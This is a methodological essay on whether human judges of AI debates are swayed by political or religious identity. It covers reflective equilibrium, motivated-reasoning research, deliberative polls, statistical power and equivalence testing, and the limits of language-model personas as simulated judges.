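A question such as assisted dying has no answer key, but a researcher can still ask what verdict a judge would reach after thinking for longer and learning more. Under a reflective standard, that verdict stands in for the correct one, and a quick verdict is good if it matches. This is attractive because most people have changed their minds about a moral question after thinking it over, and they usually trust the later view more. But a judge who spends a month on a question probably still belongs to the same party or church afterward, so the influence that an identity-sensitivity test is meant to detect may have shaped the reflective verdict too.

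### What researchers mean by reflection

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give several reasons not to rely on people's direct answers. People are biased, for instance towards their own group. They may lack knowledge, as when judging alleged malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than anyone can give them. Irving and Askell believe that the idea of a right answer still makes sense here. For them, it is the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone pointing out their biases in a way that helps them avoid those biases. They call this reflective equilibrium.

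The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for a way of testing moral principles. A person starts from their considered judgments, the ones they make calmly and confidently with nothing to gain either way, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until their principles and judgments fit together.

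Someone might believe, for example, that patients may refuse any treatment and that doctors must never cause a death. These beliefs conflict when a patient asks a doctor to switch off a ventilator. The person might decide that withdrawing treatment doesn't count as causing a death, or that a doctor may cause one if the patient wants it. That choice will affect what they think about assisted dying. Rawls distinguished only making one's existing opinions consistent from also considering rival principles and the arguments for them. He left open whether everyone would end up with the same principles.

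Rawls describes something a person can do, at least in part, but Irving and Askell describe the result of a process that nobody can complete, so nobody can observe it. They present debate as one way to approximate that result, and expect any real AI system to at best approximate it. An experimenter could try a cruder approximation by giving some judges a month and access to a library.

Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive reflection, and they are also unsure whether reflection is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing a judge's errors may not leave one definite verdict. The verdict might depend on which arguments the judge heard first.

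### Where identity enters

Suppose an experimenter asks two judges to reflect on the assisted-dying debate for a month. Marta, who leans left, is certain that nobody should have to suffer because of other people's beliefs. Joel, who leans right, is certain that a doctor should never end a life. Both judgments pass Rawls's conditions, because Marta and Joel hold them calmly and have nothing to gain from them. The conditions exclude judgments made in fear or out of self-interest, but not convictions absorbed from family or church. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected to Rawls's method on similar grounds, arguing that making a set of beliefs more coherent does not make them more credible unless some of them were credible to begin with.

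Identity also affects which sources a judge trusts. Suppose Marta and Joel both start by thinking there is a 50% chance that legal safeguards would protect patients from pressure. They then read reports from progressive institutes, which all find that safeguards work, and from conservative institutes, which all find that they fail. Each judge assigns a likelihood ratio of 3 to each report from their own side and 2 to each report from the other side. More reading drives them apart, even though both give weight to the other side's reports.

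| Invented figures: reports read from each side | Marta's belief that safeguards work | Joel's belief that safeguards work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The result is different if the evidence is lopsided. With eight reports from progressive institutes and two from conservative ones, Joel's odds that safeguards work would be 2⁸ to 3², or about 28 to 1, and he would agree with Marta. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan argues that people who weigh evidence only by their existing beliefs will never change their minds, while those who also use valid independent criteria will eventually form more accurate beliefs, but more slowly. Unlimited time could therefore correct a partial bias if the evidence clearly favours one answer. A judge with all the knowledge in the world would also know how reliable each institute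 was, but one with a month and a library would have to guess, and identity can influence the guess.

The people a judge talks to matter for a similar reason. Ilona, the judge from a persecuted minority, noticed that patients might feel pressured if a state doctor raised the option of dying. If Marta discusses the law only with her friends and Joel only with members of his church, they may never hear this objection, however long they talk.

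Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. An experimenter might class Joel's deference to his church as a bias and Marta's deference to a medical ethics committee as respect for expertise. Joel could reply that his church has thought about death for much longer than the committee. Some cases are uncontroversial, such as favouring whoever speaks first. But which moral authorities deserve trust is part of the dispute over assisted dying, so an experimenter who decides that beforehand has partly settled the debate.

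Finally, real people stop thinking at some point. Joel may read that one patient in ten felt pressured, which is what he expected, and stop reading. Marta may read the same report and keep going until she finds a flaw in the survey. Like most people, they both stop when the question seems settled, but their prior beliefs determine how soon that happens.

### The circularity

If trust, company and starting convictions influence a judge's quick verdict, they will probably influence the reflective verdict as well. The two may then match because the same influences produced both, and the match is not evidence that either is right.

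Using the match between quick and reflective verdicts as a measure of quality can give the highest score to the judge whose identity influences them most consistently. Suppose 40% of a judge's quick verdicts and 40% of the same judge's reflective verdicts are wrong. If the errors have unrelated causes, the two verdicts will match about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If one loyalty causes all the errors in both, they will match every time.

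Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them right. A quick verdict is then wrong when it matches a wrong standard or differs from a right one. Let d be the share of quick verdicts that differ from the standard, and r the share of questions on which the standard is wrong. The error rate of the quick verdicts lies between |d − r| and d + r. If quick verdicts match the standard 90% of the time, d is 10%. With a standard that is wrong 5% of the time, between 5% and 15% of quick verdicts are wrong. With a standard that is wrong 40% of the time, between 30% and 50% are. On a value question, the researcher can measure d but not r.

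The researcher could run an identity-sensitivity test on the reflective verdicts themselves. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges are still 40 points apart after a month, identity may still be distorting their reasoning, or they may simply hold different values. Distinguishing these explanations would require another standard. If the gap has closed, reflection may have removed the influence of identity, or the judges may have acquired a shared bias from the same reading list.

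Irving and Askell encounter the same problem when they discuss how to pick good judges. One of their suggestions is to filter judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. They write that such a filter would ideally not need an independent source of truth, but that researchers would need one during the experiment to find out whether the filter works. They also warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges.

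The argument is weaker against tests of identity cues, because the reflective judges can read transcripts with the cues removed. The standard will still reflect the judges' own identities, but the cues cannot have influenced it directly. It can therefore help show whether the cues moved quick verdicts towards or away from what similar people conclude without them.

### Reasoning skill and partisan division

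One premise of the circularity argument is that identity still influences people who reason carefully. Psychologists have tested a stronger claim, that careful reasoning makes partisan division worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in which people interpreted a table of data about either a skin cream or a gun ban.

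*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses fictional figures that show why this kind of problem is hard. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A reader who compares 223 with 107 may conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better.

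Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which measures both skill with numbers and readiness to use them. Each person then saw one of four tables, two about a skin cream and two about a gun ban. All four contained the same numbers, but the experimenters switched the column headings so that the correct answer was that the cream or ban helped in one version and did harm in the other. Overall, 59% of people answered wrongly. Among people at or above the 90th percentile for numeracy, 75% answered the skin-cream question correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun-ban question.

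On the gun question, people were more likely to answer correctly if the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points (plus or minus 10) for partisans with low numeracy scores and 45 points (plus or minus 14) for those with high scores. The obvious reading of the table was wrong, and they attributed the difference to skilled people working out the proportions, and so finding the correct answer, only when they disliked that reading.

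If reflection works like numeracy, Marta and Joel could end up further apart the better they reason. But the gap in this experiment widened mainly because skilled people did better when the correct answer suited them, not because anyone did worse. A wider gap after reflection could therefore come with fewer errors overall.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures might be due to small, unrepresentative samples, and a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) examined whether one of the failed replications was convincing. The tally also depends on what counts as a failure. Stagnaro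 and colleagues count *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) as a failure, but that paper reports reproducing the motivated numeracy effect and finding no extra polarisation among the most numerate.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed it was suitable. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them. The estimated identity effect hardly changed with numeracy (p = 0.94).

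On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything reversed. The advantage of a congenial answer was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and about 2 points among the rest, although the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak (p = 0.089). Taxation came closest to the original pattern, but that result was not statistically significant either.

Prior beliefs may explain some of the earlier findings. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies that statistically controlled for what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication fairly consistently magnified the effect of prior beliefs instead. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for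 this magnification and did not find it, so it is less certain than the effect of identity.

Controlling for prior beliefs may also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. According to Kahan, a person's political outlook can shape both their prior beliefs and how much weight they give new evidence. If Joel doubts safeguards because of the people he spends time with, and careful thought makes him rely more on that doubt, his identity has influenced his reflective verdict, even though the change would appear in a statistical model as an effect of his prior belief.

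The topics in these studies may also be unusual. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres surveyed two samples of Americans, 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific topics that an earlier group of participants had considered politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers on most of them. Better reasoners generally held beliefs more consistent with science, whatever their politics. In two further experiments, the researchers asked people to evaluate arguments about climate change in a partisan way, and the more sophisticated participants were, if anything, less polarised.

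Together, the studies give little support to the claim that reasoning skill generally sharpens partisan division. But the study by Stagnaro and colleagues supports the weaker premise that the circularity argument needs, because the identity effect was about as large among skilled reasoners as among others. A standard based on skilled judges' verdicts would probably contain fewer errors but still be sensitive to identity.

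These studies compare people who differ in skill, whereas a reflective standard concerns what the same person would think after more time. Tappin and Mckay's experiments are closer to this, and in them thinking harder did not weaken the influence of party cues. The tables also had a correct reading that anyone could calculate. Marta and Joel cannot calculate how much control over one's own death should matter, so the evidence that skill improves accuracy does not carry over directly.

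### What changes when opponents deliberate together

Deliberative polls test reflection more directly. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues in depth, and survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on America in One Room, where more than 500 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major national issues. A control group answered the same survey questions without taking part.

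Before the event, the researchers asked participants about 49 policy proposals, and Stanford News (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of them. Afterwards, the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, significantly so on 19. The control group matters because these 26 proposals had the widest initial gaps, and unusually wide gaps tend to look narrower on a second measurement even if nothing has happened in between. Fishkin and colleagues also found that participants disliked the other party much less after the event.

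Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that participants developed empathy as they got to know one another, and that their attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect others personally. Marta and Joel might not find this information in a library. If a participant like Ilona had been in the room, they might have heard her objection.

In *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, published by Persuasion, the researchers give a more favourable count, with significant depolarisation on all 26 proposals, especially among people who started with the most extreme views. The two counts may come from different comparisons. It is less clear how long the changes lasted. The researchers say that participants voted in the 2020 presidential election overwhelmingly in line with their post-event views. But in its 2022 teaching material, PolicyEd says that attitudes moderated in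 the short run, and asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views".

If some participants did go back, a researcher would have to decide which of their views was the reflective one, since both followed reflection and both were influenced by the people around them. On the last day, participants had the benefit of the most information and discussion, but they were also surrounded by people they had come to like. A year later, they had had more time to think but were back among their own friends and news sources.

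Participants can also move closer together without becoming more accurate. They may have learned something, or they may have softened their answers out of politeness towards people they had just met. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, panels of AI judges reached agreement through discussion without reliably improving their verdicts. The organisers of a deliberative event also choose the reading material and the speakers, so participants could converge on a view the organisers happened to favour.

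### Reasons to use reflection anyway

A researcher can accept that reflection is imperfect and still prefer it to quick verdicts. Irving and Askell give the example of news feeds trained on clicks and likes instead of people's deliberate preferences. Those preferences can be a better training target than clicks even if identity influences them.

This reply holds when quick verdicts go wrong because judges were hurried or misinformed. Stagnaro and colleagues found that more numerate people were more accurate even when the correct answer was unwelcome. Extra time also helped readers answer the hard story questions in the study by Michael and colleagues. A judge who thought most six-month prognoses were accurate and then looked up the record has probably improved their judgment.

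The reply is weaker when identity works through trust or starting convictions, because a judge with more time sees more evidence for these to influence, as happened with Marta and Joel and the evenly divided reports. The reply also assumes that the researcher can recognise an improvement. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges" as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Tetlock could identify them by checking their predictions against what happened. On assisted dying, a researcher could check whether reflection had improved a judge's factual beliefs but not whether it had improved the judge's view of what matters.

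Agreement between people who started out opposed is another reason to trust reflection. An example would be agreement between a right-leaning panel and a left-leaning panel after each has spent a month on a question with one right answer.

| Invented figures | Says yes when yes is right | Says yes when no is right | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning panel | 60 of 100 questions | 20 of 100 questions | 3 |
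| Left-leaning panel | 90 of 100 questions | 60 of 100 questions | 1.5 |

If a researcher starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely to be right, a yes from the left-leaning panel alone should raise the probability of yes to 0.60, and a yes from the right-leaning panel alone should raise it to 0.75. The right-leaning panel's yes counts for more because it goes against that panel's inclination. If the panels err independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 4.5, and a yes from both raises the probability to about 0.82.

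The calculation depends on that independence. If the left-leaning panel says yes every time the right-leaning panel does, perhaps because both read the same misleading briefing, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.75. A bias that both panels share could make the probability even lower. The calculation also does not apply if the right answer depends on the judge's values.

Deliberative polls bring opponents into the same room, which helps them learn from each other, but they no longer reach their verdicts independently. An experimenter could get some of both benefits by having the panels reflect separately and recording their verdicts before bringing them together. If the panels agreed before they met, politeness and pressure from the other side could not explain the agreement. If they agreed only afterwards, the experimenter could ask each judge which argument had changed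 their mind and check any factual claims in it.

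## Small judge samples and null results

Agreement between left-leaning and right-leaning judges means less when there are only a few of each, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. In the second assisted-dying debate, 80 of 100 judges on each side said yes. This is a null result, meaning that the test detected no identity effect, but it does not show that identity had no effect.

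### What 100 judges a side can rule out

The 200 judges are a sample of all the people who could have judged the debate, and another 200 would probably have given slightly different totals. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. As Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a method for calculating 95% intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, as long as the researchers stick to a fixed plan. For a gap between two groups, the usual approximation puts the ends of the interval this far on either side of the measured gap:

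margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who said yes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judges. With 100 judges in each group and 80% of each saying yes, the measured gap is zero, but the margin is about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be that large in either direction. For the debate with identity cues, where the measured gap was 40 points, the same formula gives a margin of about 13 points. The experimenter can be confident that removing the cues narrowed the gap, but not that it eliminated the gap.

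Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A test usually counts as detecting a gap when the 95% interval excludes zero. The table shows the power of a test with 100 judges a side and the number of judges needed for 80% power, a common target. The table assumes about half of all judges say yes, the rate at which samples vary most.

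| True gap between the groups | Chance that 100 judges a side detect it | Judges a side needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | 30% | about 390 |
| 20 points | 82% | about 95 |

With 100 judges a side, an experimenter would therefore miss a real 10-point gap about 70% of the time. Suppose the experimenter initially considers no gap and a 10-point gap equally likely. A null result happens about 95% of the time with no gap and 70% of the time with a 10-point gap, so it should raise the probability of no gap only from 50% to about 58%. With 390 judges a side, the same result would raise it to about 83%.

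Researchers often want to know whether debate changes the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning judges, which is harder to measure than the gap itself. They need to test both kinds of judges with and without a debate, then subtract one uncertain gap from another. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 780 judges in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, while detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 in total. Rahman and colleagues' claim that debate equalises performance across belief groups depends on a comparison of this kind, and they had only 68 judges.

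Asking the same judges for a verdict before and after the debate can reduce the number of judges needed, because each judge's stable leanings largely cancel out. If the two verdicts correlate at 0.5, about 390 judges a side are enough. But judges who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Carro and colleagues (2026) calculated in advance how many people they needed to detect whether the effect of prior beliefs differed between protocols, such as debate and consultancy. They assumed a medium effect by a common statistical convention and arrived at 200 people in ten groups. When accuracy is near 50%, a medium effect means that the gap between judges with true and false prior beliefs typically differs from its average across protocols by about 25 points. They recruited 507 people, which lowers the detectable difference to roughly 16 points. They could still easily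 have missed a protocol that closed a 10-point gap.

### Many verdicts from few judges

Finding suitable judges is expensive, so researchers often ask each one to judge several debates. But verdicts from one person tend to resemble each other. If a judge always favours the first speaker, the experimenter learns little more from ten of their verdicts than from one.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if one judge's verdicts are no more alike than verdicts from different judges in the same group, and 1 if each judge always gives the same verdict. If each judge gives m verdicts, the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information about a group is

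effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Rahman and colleagues collected 448 consultancy sessions from 68 judges, an average of 6.6 each. They then invited 51 of those judges to the debate phase and collected another 448 sessions, an average of 8.8 each. The table applies the formula to both phases. Its last column gives the 95% margin around a gap between two equal groups of debate judges, for verdicts near 50%.

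| Assumed correlation | Effective number, 448 sessions from 68 judges | Effective number, 448 sessions from 51 judges | Margin around the gap with 51 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 448 | 448 | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 287 | 252 | 12 points |
| 0.2 | 212 | 175 | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 118 | 92 | 20 points |
| 1 | 68 | 51 | 27 points |

If the correlation between verdicts by the same judge is 0.2, the 448 debate sessions carry as much information about the gap as 175 independent verdicts. Asking the same 51 people to judge more debates would help only a little. Each judge's identity stays the same across debates, so the effective number can never exceed 255 (51 divided by 0.2), however many debates they judge. Tests of identity cues don't have this limit, because one judge can read some debates with the cues and others without, and the experimenter can compare that judge's verdicts.

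Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated verdicts by including each participant's own tendency to be right in their regression. Clustering was apparently a minor problem in their study, since their interval for the difference between belief groups is only about 9% wider than 448 independent sessions would give. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02 between verdicts from the same participant, though the estimate is rough because the regression also adjusts for other characteristics.

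Correlation between one judge's verdicts would probably be a bigger problem for value questions than for factual ones. Someone who distrusts official advice about Covid-19 will be right about some claims and wrong about others, so that person's accuracy need not be consistent. A judge who cares a great deal about controlling their own death would tend to favour the same side in every debate about the end of life. An experimenter who treated that judge's verdicts in ten such debates as independent would report far too narrow an interval.

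Verdicts can also cluster by debate. If all 200 judges read the same assisted-dying transcript, the result might be due to one unusually good argument in it, and adding more judges would not reveal that. People who deliberate in groups influence one another, so Carro and colleagues used statistical tests that treat everyone in the same room as a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper about language models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, includes a similar warning about its own data. It reports that one effect, if it exists, is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. But the 195 test items behind that figure came from only 75 prompts, and the limit is much less secure if prompts are counted instead of items.

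### How small a gap is small enough

An experimenter who wants to show that identity has little influence needs a test designed for that purpose, such as an equivalence test. No study can show that a gap is exactly zero, but a large enough study can show that it is smaller than some limit. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses the largest gap they would tolerate, called the margin, and then tests whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. This usually means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the experimenter runs two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% risk of error.

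In the second assisted-dying debate, the 90% interval runs from about −9.3 to +9.3 points, so the result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points and fails one with a margin of 5. It would have failed both if 81 left-leaning judges had said yes instead of 80. Even if the two groups were identical in the wider population, an experiment with 100 judges a side would pass the 10-point test about one time in ten. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 270 judges a side, or about 1,100 with a margin of 5 points.

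*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that researchers often claim an effect is absent because a test found nothing significant, sometimes adding that the sample was large. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined 15 effects from a large project that repeated cancer experiments. Most of the original results were non-significant. Eleven of the 15 replications succeeded by the rule that a replication succeeds if both results are non-significant, but equivalence tests were inconclusive for 11 of the 15, with no evidence that the effect was either present or absent.

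No statistical method can supply the margin. Patra and Jha use the example of a school district testing a reading app. The district decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the spending on licences and the teachers' time. Another district could reasonably weigh money and time against children's reading differently and choose another figure. According to the 2018 paper on equivalence testing, people with a stake in a result generally do not agree on the margin.

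In a debate about assisted dying, the choice of margin depends on how much harm a wrong or unfair verdict would do and to whom, so people can choose different margins without making a statistical mistake. A developer who wants to use the verdicts for training has a reason to prefer a wide margin, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of judges needed. A disability organisation might refuse to tolerate a difference of more than 2 points, which would take about 6,900 judges a side to test.

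The same gap can matter more in some debates than in others. Suppose 53% of left-leaning judges and 47% of right-leaning judges say yes, a 6-point gap that is well within a 10-point margin. Yes would win with a large panel that was three-quarters left-leaning and lose with one that was three-quarters right-leaning. If the shares were 83% and 77%, the gap would be the same, but yes would win with either panel. Experimenters who choose one margin for a whole set of debates therefore need to consider how close the debates are likely to be.

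The experimenter should fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could look at an interval that extends to 12 points and decide that 15 is acceptable. Publishing the full interval would let readers apply a stricter margin.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Small samples can also show identity effects that don't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, a test will wrongly detect an effect in about one in 20 comparisons where there is none. An experimenter might make 20 comparisons by testing ten traits before and after the debate: party, religion, sex, ethnicity, region, age, education, income, disability and whether the judge lives in a city. If identity had no influence and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

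Reporting only the most striking of 20 comparisons would provide little evidence. The Holm correction, which Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The experimenter ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The correction also lowers power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the first and strictest threshold, an experimenter would need about 740 judges a side rather than 390. Naming one or two comparisons in advance avoids most of this loss of power.

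Checking the data repeatedly and stopping at a significant result also produces false positives. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked a two-group study up to 100 times and stopped as soon as a result was significant found a false effect in 37.6% of studies. An experimenter who recruits judges in batches and stops at the first significant gap runs the same risk.

When a real effect is modest and the sample is small, significant results also exaggerate the effect. With 100 judges a side and verdicts near 50%, a gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 40% too large. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised medical trials, which estimated that the results researchers most often report as significant are exaggerated in this way on average.

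Journals' preference for positive results adds to the problem. In a comparison of psychology articles cited by Patra and Jha, 96% of standard articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone knows the results. If the same holds for research on identity and debate, published identity effects will tend to be too large and too common, and many null results will never be published.

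Comparing subgroups by whether each one's result is significant can also mislead. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate significantly beat consultancy for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not for sceptics (p = 0.2). The direct test of the difference between the groups was not significant, so these results don't establish that the benefit differs. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found a significant pooled shift across four rhetorical devices but no significant shift for any single device, which doesn't show that any of the devices had no effect.

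### Which people the judges represent

Even a precise estimate describes only the kind of people who took part. Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. All three required English and filtered for reliability in different ways. Carro and colleagues required a 95% approval rate from previous studies, and Liu and colleagues required 100%. Liu and colleagues also excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a comprehension check or reading too quickly.

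Rahman and colleagues were the most selective in choosing judges. They surveyed 650 people in the United States, shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and demographic balance, and kept 68. For the debate phase they chose the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best during the consultancies. This probably improved the data. But identity labels seem to matter most when people have little other information, so judges who skim a transcript may be the most influenced by a bishop's name. Excluding them could make the identity effect look smaller than it would be with ordinary judges.

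The right population to sample depends on what the verdicts are for. If a developer plans to pay contractors to judge debates, a sample of online workers may be a good match. If the verdicts are supposed to represent the residents of a state considering assisted dying, the sample should resemble them, including people who don't use online work platforms, such as many of the very old.

Labels with only two categories can hide differences within each category. Suppose that half of the 100 right-leaning judges in the second debate are religious, and that 35 of the 50 religious judges and 45 of the 50 others say yes. The total is still 80 out of 100, but the two halves differ by 20 percentage points. Left and right also mean different things in different countries, so comparing left-leaning and right-leaning judges from several countries would group together people with very different politics.

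Gaps involving small groups are even harder to detect. If Ilona's minority makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 200 will contain two members on average, and about 13% of such panels will contain none. Detecting a 10-point gap between the minority and everyone else takes about 200 members of the minority, and a random sample would need about 20,000 people to include that many. Experimenters can recruit members deliberately instead, but only if they already suspect that the group matters. If the questionnaire doesn't ask about a trait such as disability, they can't detect a gap between judges with and without it, however many people take part.

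### AI personas as substitute judges

An experimenter can simulate the missing judges by giving a language model a persona, such as "a 45-year-old religious conservative from a rural area", and asking it to judge the debate as that person would. This costs very little, so a panel could include thousands of judges from any group. But a larger simulated panel only reduces random error, so if the personas misrepresent the group, the estimate will be very precise but wrong.

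Current evidence suggests that language-model personas exaggerate political identity. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three language models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of people who had answered three American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was about 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and simulated members of the same party differed less from each other than real members did. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1-Sol produced the most extreme results, possibly in part because it answered all the questions at once. Still, nothing in the findings suggests that more capable models avoid the problem.

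At those rates, a real 10-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning judges could appear as 14 to 22 points in a simulation. The usual remedies, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes or adding life stories, reduced the exaggeration mainly by making the answers more random. With one model, the simulated people's consistency when asked twice fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

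Bang and colleagues reduced the error by giving each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and its own disagreements with the party line. They also adjusted the answers to match real survey results within each party. This adjustment removes the excess party gap, but only because the researchers already know the true gap. An experimenter measuring the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning judges after a new debate has no such survey results to use.

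The wording of a persona can largely determine the result. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) simulated a social network with partisan personas and compared their feelings towards the two American parties with those in a national election survey. Full personas were more polarised than the survey respondents. Removing only the description of how the person felt about the parties reduced polarisation to the survey's level, and removing more pushed it below that level. Without the survey, no one could have told which version was right.

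Simulation seems least reliable for small groups, where it would be most useful. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two models' answers with those of American respondents to the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Adding personas did not clearly improve the overall match, and it disproportionately distorted the answers of underrepresented groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also warns that personas can misrepresent minorities and mislead comparisons between subgroups. It finds them most useful for questions on which people vary little, for instance when testing a questionnaire before using it with people.

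AI systems may also respond to identity cues differently from people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning that originally involved 8,558 people. They gave ten language models, mostly without personas, the same information about policies, party positions and arguments. No model's opinions strongly matched the pattern of human opinions across the conditions, and the models' ratings of argument strength also matched people's poorly. Claude 4.5 Haiku left too many questions unanswered to be included in any of the four comparisons. The models were fairly small or already dated, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, a null result from an AI judge is weak evidence that a party label would not sway a person.

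Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and Covid-19 beliefs of their human judges and showed it the same debates. It matched the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than without personas (67.9%). The personas were more accurate than the people they imitated, at 78.5% compared with 70.1%. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the personas reproduced few of the errors that people made. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a reason to use such judges for supervision, but a test of human bias needs judges that make the same mistakes people do.

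Instructions to the judges can also make results harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues told their AI judges to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions conflicting, so some results may reflect how the models handled the conflict rather than how a belief changes.

Researchers can still test AI judges for their own sake. If a model will give most of the verdicts in training, its own sensitivity to identity cues matters, and experimenters can measure it with thousands of edited debates at little cost. They can also use personas to find confusing wording or to choose which cues to test on people. But they still need human judges to estimate how far a cue moves human verdicts.

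## What a passed or a failed test justifies

An experimenter repeats the second assisted-dying debate with 400 new judges and adds a survey of patients. Half the judges read that a progressive institute ran the survey, and half read that a conservative institute did. In both halves, 80% say yes. A test passes if it detects no identity effect and fails if it detects one, so this test has passed.

Readers could take a pass like this to show only that the label made little difference, or to show that developers can safely train AI systems on such verdicts. Several conclusions fall between these two in strength, and each depends on something the test did not check.

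### From a passed test to a training signal

A passed test supports at least the conclusion that this label had no large effect on these judges. With 200 judges for each version, the 95% margin is about 8 points in either direction, so a much larger effect is unlikely. The result extends to similar debates only if the judges noticed the label, which the experimenter can check by asking them afterwards who ran the survey. If most don't remember, a debater who mentions the institute in every speech might still sway judges.

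Concluding that identity did not drive the verdict is a bigger step, because the institute's name must then stand in for every way identity could influence a verdict. A judge who distrusted doctors for political reasons before the debate will still distrust them whichever institute ran the survey, and opposite reactions to the label may have cancelled out. An experimenter could support the conclusion by varying several cues, using mirrored questions, comparing judges from different groups and asking about their beliefs beforehand. Passing all of these tests would be fairly good evidence if the experimenter chose them in advance and the samples were large enough to detect the effects that matter.

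Passing the test also doesn't show that the verdict matches what the judges would say on reflection. That inference assumes identity was the main thing reflection would have corrected, but a judge may have skimmed the transcript or misread a figure. Researchers can check by giving some judges a month to reflect and comparing their verdicts with the original, which makes the identity-sensitivity test almost unnecessary for this purpose.

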